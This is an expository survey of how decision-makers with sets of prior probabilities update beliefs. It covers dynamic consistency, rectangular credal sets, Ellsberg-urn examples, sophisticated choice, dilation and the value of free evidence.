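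Lim and Park's own proposal lets Nature move second but limits its choices. The statistician assigns probabilities to the possible data and decides in advance which beliefs to consider after each result, such as all those confined to a confidence interval. The statistician then evaluates each action by its worst case within that set. The resulting rule is consistent by construction. In the treatment example, with regret as the criterion and an ordinary confidence interval for the difference between treatments, the rule picks the treatment that did better in the sample.

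### Enlarging the set of beliefs

For Gamma-minimax, Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, identifies a set of priors under which the actions chosen by prior-by-prior updating would have been a good plan from the start. The before-data version of the criterion picks the best rule under the original set of priors, Γ. The after-data version updates every prior in Γ and picks the best action for the observed data, which can differ from what the before-data rule prescribes. Lim constructs a larger set, Γ*, which combines the probabilities of the data with any posteriors from the updated set, chosen separately for each possible result. A rule that is minimax over Γ* before the data prescribes the same actions as the after-data version.

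The larger set can contain beliefs that the agent had ruled out. In Lim's example, a policy had an effect of either −2 or 2 in a study population, with equal probability, and its effect in the target population is within 1 of that. Suppose a report gives the right sign with probability 0.9, and the agent is sure the target effect averages zero. Then, under every prior in the agent's set, the expected target effect is −t if the study effect was −2 and t if it was 2, for some t from 1 to 3.

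After a bad report, the expected effect is −0.8t, and its worst value is −2.4, at t = 3. After a good report, it is 0.8t, and its worst value is 0.8, at t = 1. The two reports are equally likely, so under Γ* a plan to approve the policy whatever the report is worth −0.8 on average. The same plan is worth exactly zero under every prior the agent started with. The difference arises because the worst case uses t = 3 after a bad report and t = 1 after a good one, which no single prior in the original set does.

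Lim argues that an agent should use the after-data version only if Γ* adds no beliefs about the state. Where every prior gives the data the same probabilities, Lim proves that Γ* adds none exactly when two conditions hold. The agent must have fixed probabilities for everything the data could help to distinguish, and its set of priors must let the distribution within each group of states that the data can't tell apart be chosen separately. The example would meet both conditions if the agent dropped its belief that the effect averages zero.

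The urn falls outside that theorem because its priors disagree about the probability of "not yellow". The enlarged set still exists and is rectangular, but it includes urns with about 31 to 51 black balls instead of exactly 40. If yellow pays 1, backing red is then worth 4/7 instead of 2/3, while backing black is still worth 7/12. An agent that planned with this set would choose black from the start and keep to it, but it would no longer make the typical Ellsberg choice.

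### One belief for many decisions

Che and colleagues try to reduce the dependence on goals by seeking a "general-purpose" belief. They point out that worst-case beliefs tailored to one decision depend sensitively on its payoffs and are often extreme. Their agent instead commits in advance to one rule for turning data into beliefs and uses it for every decision. The rule minimises the worst-case expected gap between the agent's belief and the posterior of someone who knows how reliable the data are.

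In the simplest case, two states are equally likely, and the agent sees one signal whose accuracy could be anything from 1/2 (useless) to 1 (perfect). Suppose the agent wants to minimise the worst-case squared error between its probability and the one it would hold if it knew the accuracy. It should then give the state that the signal favours a probability of 3/4. The worst-case prior gives probability 1/2 to the signal being useless and 1/2 to it being perfect.

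This belief depends on how the agent measures the gap, but not on the payoffs of any particular bet. With logarithmic loss, the same calculation gives 4/5. Che and colleagues interpret each measure as a weighting of the decisions the agent expects to face. Squared error weights decisions equally, whatever the probability at which the agent would change its choice, while logarithmic loss gives more weight to decisions where that probability is near 0 or 1. Two agents that expect different kinds of decisions will therefore still draw different conclusions from the same signal.

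## Recursive multiple priors, which restrict beliefs so that goals drop out

Che and colleagues look for one belief that an agent can use for many decisions. Epstein and Schneider instead keep the maxmin rule for each decision and limit which credal sets the agent may hold. If the set has the right shape for the order in which information will arrive, an agent that updates prior by prior will stick to its plans, whatever its utility function. They call the theory *recursive multiple-priors utility*.

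Epstein and Schneider base their case on a parallel with Bayes' rule. Agents often can't commit to a course of action, so a theory of their behaviour has to connect their current preferences with their later ones. Without dynamic consistency, the theory also has to explain how an agent's present and future selves settle their disagreements. For an expected-utility maximiser, dynamic consistency implies Bayes' rule. Economists had not agreed on a rule for updating sets of priors, so Epstein and Schneider imposed dynamic consistency to see whether it would determine one. It implies prior-by-prior updating, but it also restricts which sets of priors an agent can have.

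### Axioms for a fixed event tree

The agent's information arrives along a fixed *event tree*. Each node stands for what the agent could know at a certain time, and each branch for a message it could receive next. An act gives the agent some consumption in each period, and the agent ranks acts at every node. Epstein and Schneider place five axioms on these rankings.

- *Conditional preference.* The ranking at a node depends only on what the agent knows there, and it satisfies consequentialism.
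- *Multiple priors.* At every node, the ranking satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms for the maxmin rule.
- *Risk preference.* The agent ranks lotteries with known odds in the same way at every node.
- *Dynamic consistency.* Between acts that are the same up to now, a preference that the agent will have whatever it learns next is one it already has.
- *Full support.* The agent does not dismiss any event in the tree as impossible.

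An agent satisfies all five if and only if it has a rectangular credal set, updates it prior by prior, and at each node maximises the lowest expected sum of discounted utilities. The credal set and discount factor are unique, and so is the utility function, apart from its zero point and unit. An observer can therefore identify the agent's beliefs and goals separately at every node, including after evidence arrives. *Recursive maxmin preferences and rectangular priors* (Amarante and Siniscalchi, 2019) gives a simpler proof.

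### Rectangular sets and backward calculation

Suppose the next message will tell the agent whether an event E has occurred. Any prior then has three parts: the probability of E, the conditional probabilities if E occurs, and the conditional probabilities if it does not. A credal set C is rectangular for this message if the agent can take the three parts from three different priors in C and always end up with another prior in C. In symbols, for all m, p and p′ in C, the mixture

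m(E) · p(· | E) + m(not E) · p′(· | not E)

must also be in C. In a longer tree, the same must hold at every node.

Rectangularity places no limit on what the agent may believe about the next message. Epstein and Schneider show that a modeller can pick any closed, convex set of probabilities for the next message at each node, and that exactly one rectangular set of priors fits all these choices. That set contains every prior whose probabilities for the next message at each node are among those chosen.

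The agent can then work out the value of an act from the end of the tree backwards. If c is the act, u the utility function and δ the discount factor, its value at time t is

V_t(c) = min { u(c_t) + δ · E_m[V_{t+1}(c)] : m ∈ M_t },

where M_t is the set of probabilities for the next message at the current node. The agent first values the act at each node that could come next, then takes the worst average of those values.

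Epstein and Schneider's simplest example is an *ambiguous random walk*, a quantity that moves up or down by one each period. The agent knows only that the chance of an upward step is between 0.4 and 0.6. A bet pays 1 if the next two steps go in opposite directions. Whichever way the first step goes, the lowest chance that the second goes the other way is 0.4. The bet will therefore be worth 0.4 after the first step, so it is worth 0.4 now.

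### Why the minimum splits into stages

In the urn, let q be the probability of "not yellow" and b the probability of black once the agent has heard "not yellow". If yellow pays y, a bet on black has an expected payoff of

q · b + (1 − q) · y.

When the set is rectangular, the agent can choose b without regard to q. Since q is positive, the lowest b gives the lowest payoff for every value of q. The agent can therefore find the worst conditional value of the bet first and the worst q afterwards. Writing W for the worst conditional value of any bet after "not yellow", its value beforehand is

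V = min over q of { q · W + (1 − q) · y }.

Raising W always raises V. The payoff on yellow affects which q is worst, but it affects the bets on black and red in the same way, so the bet with the higher W is also better in advance. This holds for every y and every utility function, so the agent never has reason to depart from its plan.

With the original credal set, the calculation fails because the agent knows that 40 balls are black, which fixes q · b at 1/3. When yellow pays 1, the worst prior for red after "not yellow" is the one with 30 red balls, but the prior with 50 red balls gives "not yellow" its highest probability. Taking each stage's worst case separately gives 3/4 · 3/7 + 1/4 = 4/7, but the bet's actual value is 2/3.

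The argument also runs in the other direction, from dynamic consistency to rectangularity.

1. By dynamic consistency, an act's value now depends only on its current payoff and its values after each possible message, and improving those later values never lowers it.
2. Some acts have payoffs that the next message settles completely. The maxmin rule values these by the worst probabilities for that message, so the agent must combine later values in the same way.
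3. Each later value is itself a minimum over the agent's beliefs after the message. Substituting these minima gives a single minimum over every combination of message probabilities and later beliefs.
4. The current value is also a minimum over the current credal set. By Gilboa and Schmeidler's uniqueness result, only one closed, convex set can represent the ranking, so the current set must contain all the combinations.

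Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves a corresponding result for planning algorithms. Stage-by-stage calculation is correct for every reward function only if the convex hull of the set of possible transition probabilities is rectangular.

### The cost in the urn

An agent that will first hear whether the ball is yellow can make its credal set rectangular by adding the missing combinations. This gives the *rectangular hull*, the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one. Lim's enlarged set Γ* is a hull of this kind. In the urn's hull, q still ranges from 7/12 to 3/4 and b from 4/9 to 4/7, but they now vary independently, so the probability of black, q · b, ranges from 7/27 to 3/7. The agent therefore no longer knows the proportion of black, the only one it knew before, while the ranges for red and yellow stay the same.

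| Payoff on yellow | Black, original set | Red, original set | Black, hull | Red, hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.259 | 0.250 |
| 1/4 | 0.396 | 0.354 | 0.363 | 0.354 |
| 1/2 | 0.458 | 0.458 | 0.458 | 0.446 |
| 3/4 | 0.521 | 0.563 | 0.521 | 0.509 |
| 1 | 0.583 | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0.571 |

With the hull, black is better in every row, so the Ellsberg pattern disappears. Ann and Ben disagree about the value of the concert ticket, but both now plan to bet on black and do so after learning "not yellow".

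This agreement requires the agent to make choices that are hard to defend. The agent values a plain bet on black at 7/27, or about 0.26. It would therefore swap that bet for a lottery ticket with a known 30% chance of the same prize, even though it knows that a third of the balls are black.

### Where the model is meant to apply

Epstein and Schneider discuss an urn of this kind and accept that their model reverses an intuitive choice. They conclude that ambiguity makes dynamic consistency "problematic" in some settings, and they try to identify which ones. The problem arises when the agent has firm preferences between acts whose payoffs depend on more than the next message. This is true of the urn because "not yellow" leaves open whether the ball is black or red, and the agent's knowledge that 40 balls are black applies to the two stages together.

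They argue that people in macroeconomics and finance usually describe an uncertain environment one step at a time. An investor may have a range of probabilities for next month's returns given what has happened so far, and this range can change with experience. In one of their examples, large forecast errors widen the range of averages that the agent considers possible for the next observation, and the effect fades gradually. Such a description already yields a rectangular set, so the agent doesn't have to enlarge the set and lose a known fact by doing so.

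This defence depends on the uncertainty being new at each step. Suppose the agent thinks the random walk has a fixed but unknown bias between 0.4 and 0.6. With a bias of p, two steps go in opposite directions with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at least 0.48. The rectangular hull contains priors under which the bias changes after the first step, so the minimum probability of winning a bet on opposite steps falls to 0.4. An agent learning about something fixed, such as the contents of an urn or the quality of an instrument, faces the same problem as the urn agent.

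Epstein and Schneider also have a reply for agents whose natural description of the world is not rectangular. They distinguish the probability laws that an agent considers possible from the priors that represent its preferences. Only the priors reflect the agent's reasoning, including its backward calculation. An agent could therefore consider every distribution within some distance of a reference model possible, and use the hull of that set to make decisions. On this reading, the agent uses the priors with 31 black balls in the urn's hull for planning, and they are not its opinions about the urn. The distinction answers the charge that the agent has forgotten what it knew, but the agent still prefers the 30% lottery ticket. Epstein and Schneider see no such counterintuitive choice in their distance example, though they admit they can't prove there is none.

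Epstein and Schneider are more confident in their criticism of weaker forms of consistency. In the version of Hansen and Sargent's *robust control* model that they examine, the agent keeps to the plan it judged best, but its later ranking of other acts need not match its earlier one. Hanany and Klibanoff's consistency axiom is similar in this respect. Epstein and Schneider object that carrying out one plan can't be the theory's whole purpose, because an agent with a single well-chosen prior would carry out the same plan.

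They also show that behaviour in this model can depend on events that did not happen. In an everyday version of their example, two savers with the same preferences learn after one period whether the economy is in a boom or a slump. Both turn out to be in a boom, with the same wealth and the same prices from then on. They differ only in the prices they would have faced in a slump. Their spending plans from that point differ under robust control but are the same under recursive multiple priors.

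### Adding priors that nobody held

Later work examines when an agent is justified in moving from its original set to the hull. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, treat the credal set as a panel of experts, each with one prior. As in *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, the agent follows the experts when they all agree on a comparison and otherwise uses the maxmin rule.

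Bastianello and colleagues let the panel reassess its judgements before any information arrives, under three requirements. Reassessment may remove agreement but not create it. It must keep every agreed comparison between a sure outcome and a bet on the next message, and every comparison that the experts would agree on after hearing the message. The most cautious reassessment that meets these requirements, the one that leaves the fewest agreed comparisons, is unanimity over the rectangular hull. In effect, the panel gains new members who combine one expert's view of which message will arrive with other experts' views of what follows it, and each new member has a veto.

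Their example, which uses the same numbers as Epstein and Schneider's, is an urn with 90 balls. Every expert knows that 30 are red, and between 15 and 45 are blue. Once the panel allows for learning whether the drawn ball is green, the new members' estimates of the number of red balls range from 18 to 50. The value of a bet on "blue or green" falls from 2/3 of the prize to 4/9. The experts had all agreed that red has a chance of 1/3, but the requirements do not preserve that agreement, because it concerns neither the first message alone nor what follows it. Someone who wants the panel to respect all the evidence its members share therefore has a reason to reject the requirements.

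Other papers start from probabilistic information given to the agent, instead of from experts. Ceron and Vergopoulos (2020), in *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors*, derive the agent's own set of priors as the hull of that information. *Dynamically consistent preferences under imprecise probabilistic information* concludes more loosely that dynamic consistency may lead the agent to adopt priors that its information excludes, and that under further axioms these priors all lie within the hull.

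More accurate information can make the enlargement worse. In Lim's policy example, the hull adds no beliefs about the policy's effect if the report is useless. It adds more as the report becomes more accurate, and with a perfect report the restriction to an average of zero disappears. Under the hull, the value of always approving the policy falls steadily from 0 to −1 as the report improves, even though that plan ignores the report.

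### Beliefs that depend on the order of information

With a rectangular set, updating does not depend on the payoffs, but the set itself depends on the event tree. The urn agent, for example, could start with the original credal set and enlarge it only as far as its event tree requires.

| First message | Probability of black | Preferred bet if yellow pays 0 | Preferred bet if yellow pays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
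| The exact colour | 1/3 | Black | Red |
| Whether the ball is black | 1/3 | Black | Red |
| Whether the ball is red | 7/27 to 3/7 | Black | Black |
| Whether the ball is yellow | 7/27 to 3/7 | Black | Black |

If the agent will first hear whether the ball is black, the original set of priors is already rectangular, because the chance of black is fixed at 1/3 and the agent can combine it with any allowed split between red and yellow. The agent can then still make the Ellsberg choices, but not if the first message reveals whether the ball is red, or whether it is yellow.

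If every colour has a positive probability, an agent can use the same rectangular set whichever message comes first only if that set contains a single prior. Epstein and Schneider draw the possible priors as points in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty that the ball is a particular colour. If the first message is whether the ball is yellow, a rectangular set is the region between two lines parallel to the side opposite the yellow corner and two rays from that corner. If the first message is whether the ball is black, the rays start from the black corner and the lines are parallel to the side opposite it. Inside the triangle, these two shapes can coincide only at a single point.

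Lim reports a similar result for statistical data, based on work by Ellis in 2018. Suppose a statistician knows how likely each result is in each state, and every result is possible in every state. Then a set of joint beliefs about states and results can be rectangular both for learning the state first and for learning the result first only if it contains a single prior over the states. Lim adds that statisticians often call a set rectangular without saying which order they mean, which can mislead because the order that matters for decisions is the one in which the data come first.

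The order in which the agent learns things can matter even when it has nothing to decide. A bet on black is worth 1/3 if the agent will hear the exact colour at once, but only 7/27 if it will first hear whether the ball is yellow. If it compared the two arrangements by these values, it would give up as much as 2/27 to avoid the intermediate message. More generally, according to *Updating uncertainty-averse preferences* (Li, 2022), an agent can always build prior-by-prior updating into a dynamically consistent recursive model if it gives up reduction and cares about when it learns things.

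This is still an improvement over goal-dependent updating when the schedule of information is fixed, because two agents with the same original set and schedule will have the same hull and posteriors, whatever their goals. The improvement is less secure if the agent can choose what to find out. An agent that can ask either "Is it black?" or "Is it yellow?" has no fixed event tree, and its choice of question will usually depend on its payoffs.

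### Matching conditions for other preferences

The smooth model has a counterpart to rectangularity, but few agents can satisfy it. In *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) consider an ambiguity-averse agent that will first learn which of two events has occurred, with at least two states possible in each. Dynamic consistency and consequentialism both hold if there is no ambiguity about which event will occur, or no ambiguity about what follows. Otherwise, both can hold only if the curve that the agent applies to expected utilities is exponential, so that adding the same amount of utility to every outcome doesn't change its attitude to ambiguity.

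An exponential curve suffices only if all the agent's beliefs about what follows an event rank acts on that event in the same way. These beliefs may still vary with how probable the agent takes the event to be. A modeller can instead apply the smooth rule afresh at each stage and calculate backwards, as Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji do. This makes the agent consistent by construction, but outside the cases just described, no smooth model over the full set of states reproduces the agent's initial ranking.

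Variational preferences are less restrictive than recursive multiple priors. Li explains that, when evidence arrives on a fixed schedule, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini found a "no-gain" condition that links the penalties an agent puts on priors before the evidence to those it uses afterwards.

Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, extend the idea to any agent that has recursive preferences and favours a plan whose discounted utility is higher in every state. Their condition, *generalized rectangularity*, requires the agent to get the same value for a plan whether it evaluates the whole future at once or one stage at a time. Such an agent's aversion to ambiguity can't change as it becomes better or worse off. If it also satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion, its preferences must be variational, a class that includes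 the maxmin rule. Marinacci and colleagues suggest using the condition to test for dynamic consistency. An experimenter would work out from a person's choices how they value whole plans, then check whether any rule for valuing one stage at a time could give the same values.

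## Updating every prior and anticipating one's later choices

Epstein and Schneider ensure that an agent will still want to follow its plans by changing its credal set before the evidence arrives. An agent can instead keep its original set, apply Bayes' rule to every prior in it, and accept that it will sometimes want to depart from its plan. On this view, the agent's beliefs about the ball should depend only on what it knew and what it has learned, and if it no longer wants to carry out an earlier plan, the mistake was in how it planned.

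After learning "not yellow", Ann and Ben have the same information about the urn. But under Hanany and Klibanoff's largest rule, her probability for black is at least 1/2 and his is at most 1/2, because they value a concert ticket differently. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, objects that under such rules the same information can appear to remove ambiguity in one decision problem and preserve it in another. This is odd because most economists think ambiguity depends on what information the agent has.

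### An axiom for keeping every prior

Pires found a condition that singles out prior-by-prior updating. If the agent is indifferent between an act f and a constant payoff y after learning that event E occurred, then before learning this it must be indifferent between y and the act that yields f's payoff on E and y elsewhere.

In the urn, a bet on black is worth 4/9 after "not yellow", so the agent should value (1, 0, 4/9) at 4/9 in advance. It does, because the act's lowest expected utility is 1/3 + 1/4 × 4/9 = 4/9, at *a* = 5/12. Similarly, a bet on red is worth 3/7 after "not yellow", and the agent values (0, 1, 3/7) at 3/7 in advance, with the lowest expected utility at *a* = 1/4.

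Under any prior p, the filled-in act is worth

p(E) × (value of f given E) + (1 − p(E)) × y.

If y is the lowest conditional value of f, this average is at least y under every prior and exactly y under one of them, so the agent values the filled-in act at y. If the agent had dropped one of the posteriors, some act would be worth less under that posterior than under all those it kept, because the kept set is closed and convex. The agent would set y too high for that act, and the filled-in version would be worth less than y in advance. Adding a posterior that came from no prior would make y too low for some act. Under the axiom, the agent must therefore keep exactly the posteriors that Bayes' rule gives, provided every prior gives E a positive probability.

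Gilboa and Schmeidler's rules assign the same fixed payoff outside E to every act, whereas Pires's rule assigns each act its own value there. Siniscalchi restates Pires's axiom as a limited form of dynamic consistency that covers only comparisons between an act and a sure prize. Bets on black and red are both uncertain, so the axiom doesn't cover the choice between them, and an agent can satisfy it and still reverse its plan.

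The statistician Peter Walley arrived at the same rule in his 1991 theory of imprecise probability, where an agent's lower probability for an event is the highest price it would pay for a bet that returns 1 if the event occurs. The lower probability conditional on E is the highest price it would pay for the same bet with a full refund if E does not occur. An agent that pays μ for such a bet on black gains 1 − μ on black, loses μ on red and breaks even on yellow. Its expected gain is 1/3 − μ(1/3 + *a*), whose lowest value is zero when μ = 4/9. Adding μ to all three payoffs turns the bet into Pires's act (1, 0, μ), so Walley's condition agrees with Pires's. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, describe Walley's *generalised Bayes rule* as a very widely used way to update imprecise probabilities.

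The rule gives the same result whatever order the evidence arrives in. Pires concedes that the rule may look extreme, because the agent keeps using priors that gave very little probability to what happened. Augustin, in *On the Suboptimality of the Generalized Bayes Rule and Robust Bayesian Procedures*, warns that a statistician who follows the rule can end up with a suboptimal plan.

### Planning around one's later choices

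In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz studied a similar conflict in people whose tastes change over time. He suggested that a consistent planner should choose the best plan "among those that [s]he will actually follow". Economists now call this *sophisticated choice*. The agent works backwards, predicting what it will choose after each message, using the posteriors it will then have, and removing every plan it would not carry out. It then picks the best of the remaining plans by its current preferences.

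Siniscalchi illustrates this with an Ellsberg urn and a safe option that the agent can take only before it hears the message. Suppose that in the 120-ball urn, the safe option pays 1/2 if the ball is black or red, and the same as the bets if it is yellow. The agent can take the safe option, or wait to hear whether the ball is yellow and then name a colour.

| Payoff on yellow | Wait, then back black | Wait, then back red | Safe option | Sophisticated choice |
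|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.292 | Wait, then back black |
| 1 | 0.583 | 0.667 | 0.625 | Safe option |

When yellow pays 1, the agent would most like to wait and then bet on red. But it knows that after waiting it would bet on black, so it takes the safe option.

Because of this foresight, the agent would also pay up to 1/12 to back red without hearing whether the ball is yellow. If a yellow ball pays y, the agent will pay at most y/6 − 1/12 when y is above 1/2. When y is below 1/2, the agent would back black anyway, so it has no reason to avoid the message.

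Foresight protects the agent from one kind of loss. The unsophisticated agent described earlier turned down a bonus of 0.01 for committing to black and then backed black anyway, whereas a sophisticated agent takes the bonus. But the sophisticated agent can still do worse in every state than it would have done under another plan. If it pays 0.05 to avoid the message and backs red, it receives (−0.05, 0.95, 0.95). Had it listened for free and backed red after "not yellow", it would have received (0, 1, 1). Defenders reply that this second plan was never available, because the agent would not have followed it. That is fair, but a critic can reply that the agent's own updating rule made the plan unavailable.

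Some critics also dislike treating one agent as a series of opponents. Strotz himself wrote that an individual over time is "an infinity of individuals". Siniscalchi avoids this by starting only from the agent's preferences before any evidence arrives, and applying them to whole decision problems as well as to acts. When yellow pays 1, the agent values a later choice between black and red exactly as much as a commitment to black, but less than a commitment to red. An observer can infer from these rankings that the agent expects to choose black but would rather choose red.

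Siniscalchi's sophistication condition applies only where the agent will have a strict preference later. Where the agent will be indifferent, a separate condition lets it follow whichever option it preferred earlier. The two cases must be separated because if an agent that will be indifferent between two acts later had to be indifferent between them now, then under mild conditions the sure-thing principle would hold and the Ellsberg choices would be impossible.

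### Evidence that widens the range

The first main drawback of updating every prior is *dilation*. Dilation occurs when learning the evidence would widen an agent's range of probabilities for an event, whatever the evidence turns out to be.

Gong and Meng discuss an example from the statistician Andrew Gelman. A boxer fights a wrestler, and someone tosses a fair coin. A witness to both reports whether they "match", meaning that the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won. Suppose the agent thinks the boxer's chance of winning, p, is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9, and that the toss has no effect on the fight. A match then has probability 1/2 under every prior, so

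P(heads | match) = (p/2) / (1/2) = p

P(heads | no match) = ((1 − p)/2) / (1/2) = 1 − p.

Before the report, the agent's probability for heads is exactly 1/2. After either report, it ranges from 0.1 to 0.9.

Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman worked out in 1993 when dilation can happen. One of their results is that the credal set must contain a prior under which the event A and the evidence B are independent. If learning B widens the range of probabilities for A in both directions, then some prior makes A less likely given B and another makes it more likely. The credal set contains every weighted average of these two priors. As the weight shifts from the first to the second, the association between A and B changes from negative to positive, so A and B are independent under some average. In the coin example, this happens at p = 1/2. Dilation therefore cannot happen to an agent that knows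 the direction of the association.

Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) call the effect a "uniform loss of precision" in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*. The agent knows in advance that its range for heads will be 0.1 to 0.9, but if it adopted that range immediately, it would forget that the coin is fair. No single prior makes heads unlikely after both reports. A prior that gives heads 0.1 after a match gives it 0.9 after no match, and the average is 1/2.

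In another of Gong and Meng's examples, dilation seems quite reasonable. Two patients, Oreta and Tang, enter a trial in which a fair random draw gives one of them treatment I and the other treatment II. Before the draw, the probability that Oreta improves more is 1/2, because she is equally likely to get either treatment. Once the agent knows who got which treatment, the probability depends on which treatment is better. The agent has no information about that, so its range becomes 0 to 1. The random draw kept the agent's ignorance of the treatments from affecting the probability until the agent learned the result.

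An agent can have reason to avoid information even without dilation. If the urn agent is told whether the ball is yellow, no colour's probability range widens around its old range under both possible answers. The agent still pays to avoid being told, because the answer would remove its hedge between red and yellow.

### Paying not to know

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of an agent with a single prior. The evidence lets the agent choose the best act for each case instead of one act for all cases. On average, this does at least as well as any single act.

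*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows how this fails for a set of priors. A fair coin toss selects one of two urns, X and Y, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is not. If the agent knows that X holds only black marbles and Y only white, the bet is worth 1 on average. Learning which urn was selected raises the agent's expected payoff to 1.5, because it can then decline the bet if the urn is Y.

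Now suppose the agent knows only that each urn holds 10 marbles and that 10 of the 20 are black. The bet is still worth 1. But once the agent learns which urn was selected, the expected payoff could be anything from −1 to 3. A maxmin agent then declines the bet, whichever urn it is, and gets nothing. It will therefore pay any amount below 1 to avoid learning which urn was selected.

Each prior taken alone favours learning, by Good's theorem, but it doesn't follow that the agent should learn. Bradley and Steele explain why by comparing the credal set to a committee. Mrs Black thinks all the black marbles are in X, and Mr White thinks they are all in Y. Each would want to learn which urn it is if they alone could then decide whether to bet. But the committee decides by its worst case and will decline the bet whatever it hears. Members who foresee this agree that it is better not to learn.

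One objection is that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, since the agent could take the evidence and ignore it. Siniscalchi replies that an agent that receives information also loses a commitment. If the agent could bind itself to a plan in advance, extra information would only add options, so it could never hurt. If it can't, it has to weigh the information against the commitment.

One of Siniscalchi's examples shows how large the loss can be. An agent sees a signal, then guesses whether a state is α or β, and wins 1 if the guess is correct. The state and the signal are both α with probability 0.9 under one prior, and both β with probability 0.9 under another. Each of the two possible mismatches has probability 0.05 under both priors, and the credal set contains all mixtures of these two priors. The signal is therefore right 90% of the time under every prior in the set.

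Without the signal, an agent that cannot randomise has a worst-case chance of winning of 0.05. If it could commit to following the signal, that chance would be 0.9. But after the agent sees α, its probability for α ranges from 0 to 0.947, so its worst-case chance of winning is 0 if it guesses α and 0.053 if it guesses β. The agent therefore guesses against whichever signal it sees, and wins 10% of the time. Seeing the signal for free still improves its worst case by 0.05, but with commitment the improvement would have been 0.85. This is a more serious problem than paying a small fee to avoid a message, because the agent bets against a signal it knows is reliable.

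Bradley and Steele accept the objection as it applies to maxmin. They report Seidenfeld's general argument against rules that rank every pair of acts but violate the independence axiom. An agent following such a rule may prefer A to B, yet prefer a gamble between B and C to the same gamble between A and C. If it learns the gamble's result before choosing between A and B, it will choose A, and so end up with the gamble it likes less. It will therefore pay to choose before learning the result.

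Their own solution keeps prior-by-prior updating but gives up the complete ranking of options. The agent rules out an option only if some other option has a higher expected utility under every prior. This rule never forbids gathering free evidence. For any given prior, the act that is best under it after each possible result is still permissible, so an agent who learns may end up choosing those acts. By Good's theorem, the expected utility of doing so under that prior is at least as high as that of declining to learn. Declining therefore cannot rule out learning.

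In the marble example, Mrs Black calculates that learning could be worth −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5, depending on what the committee does later. Paying a small fee δ to avoid learning is worth 1 − δ, which falls within that range, so the rule permits both learning and paying to avoid it. Bradley and Steele conclude that rationality requires only that an agent never be obliged to avoid free evidence, and they argue that no plausible rule for sets of priors can do better. Their argument defends updating every prior, but not the maxmin agent.

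### Requiring every prior to agree

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a similar standard in 1986, under which an agent prefers one act to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every prior. If neither act is better under every prior, the agent has no preference between them. *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty* (Beissner and Zierhut, 2019) shows that prior-by-prior updating is dynamically consistent for such agents.

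Bewley's agent always compares two acts under the same prior, so the argument for a single prior applies to each prior separately. If f and g pay the same outside E, then f is better under every prior exactly when it is better under every posterior, so the agent's preference between them is the same before and after learning E. The argument fails for a maxmin agent, who can evaluate f under one prior and g under another.

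In the urn, black is better than red when *a* is below 1/3 and worse when it is above. Bewley's agent therefore has no preference between them, before or after learning "not yellow", whatever yellow pays. Bewley settles such cases by assuming *inertia*, meaning that the agent keeps its current plan unless another is better under every prior. After learning "not yellow", the agent therefore keeps the bet it had planned, whether red or black.

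Beissner and Zierhut point out that without inertia, the agent could switch back and forth between two such plans for no reason. With inertia, the agent can be very reluctant to switch. If it plans to back red for a prize of 1, it will not switch to black until black pays more than 1.25, and if it plans to back black, it will not switch to red until red pays more than 1.33. These thresholds are the same before and after the evidence, so the agent is consistent, but its choice depends on which plan it started with.

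Bewley's agent may make the Ellsberg choices, but its preferences do not explain them. The agent could use the maxmin rule to settle the comparisons on which its priors disagree, as in *Objective and Subjective Rationality*. That would make the agent decisive and explain the Ellsberg choices, but would also bring back the reversal after "not yellow".

Beissner and Zierhut apply the model to financial markets. If all traders update prior by prior, every equilibrium is dynamically consistent, and also efficient when traders can insure against every contingency. For some other updating rules, they construct a market whose only equilibria are inefficient. But updating every prior can spread ambiguity to events whose probability the agent knew. In the urn, the probability of black goes from exactly 1/3 to a range from 4/9 to 4/7. Maximum likelihood updating keeps it precise, at 4/9, but makes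 betting on red strictly better, so the agent abandons a plan to bet on black. Beissner and Zierhut prove that no rule whose posteriors all come from priors in the set can guarantee both that agents keep to their plans and that ambiguity doesn't spread to events of known probability.

### Discarding priors that predicted badly

The agent in Siniscalchi's signal example bets against a reliable signal because it keeps a prior that gave the signal it saw a probability of only 0.05. Maximum likelihood updating would solve this by keeping only the best predictor, but that also removes priors that predicted almost as well. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* proposes a compromise. The agent keeps a prior p if

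p(E) ≥ ρ × (highest probability that any prior gave E),

where ρ is a threshold between 0 and 1, and then applies Bayes' rule to the priors it has kept. A threshold of 0 gives prior-by-prior updating, and a threshold of 1 gives maximum likelihood. In the signal example, a threshold of 1/2 gives the state named by the signal a probability of at least 0.89, so the agent follows the signal.

In the urn, the probability of "not yellow" ranges from 7/12 to 3/4. A threshold ρ of up to 7/9 keeps every prior. Higher thresholds drop the urns with the fewest red balls, which raises the worst-case probability of red but leaves that of black at 4/9. The agent bets on black if ρ is below 0.8 and on red if it is above. At exactly 0.8, the agent is indifferent between the colours but would abandon either plan for the earlier hedge of 19/36. Because the threshold may vary with the event but not with the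 payoff on yellow, at least one of the agent's two plans always fails.

The order of the evidence can also matter. After an early message, an agent may discard a prior that it would have kept if it had received all the evidence together. Prior-by-prior updating is the only threshold rule that avoids this for every credal set.

Under the *relative maximum likelihood* rule, the agent instead moves its whole credal set part of the way towards the priors that best predicted the evidence, then applies Bayes' rule. The two methods give the same ranges for the urn because it has only one unknown proportion, and moving a tenth of the way has the same effect there as a threshold of 0.8. With more unknowns, the methods can differ because the relative rule may keep a prior while dropping another that gave the evidence a higher probability.

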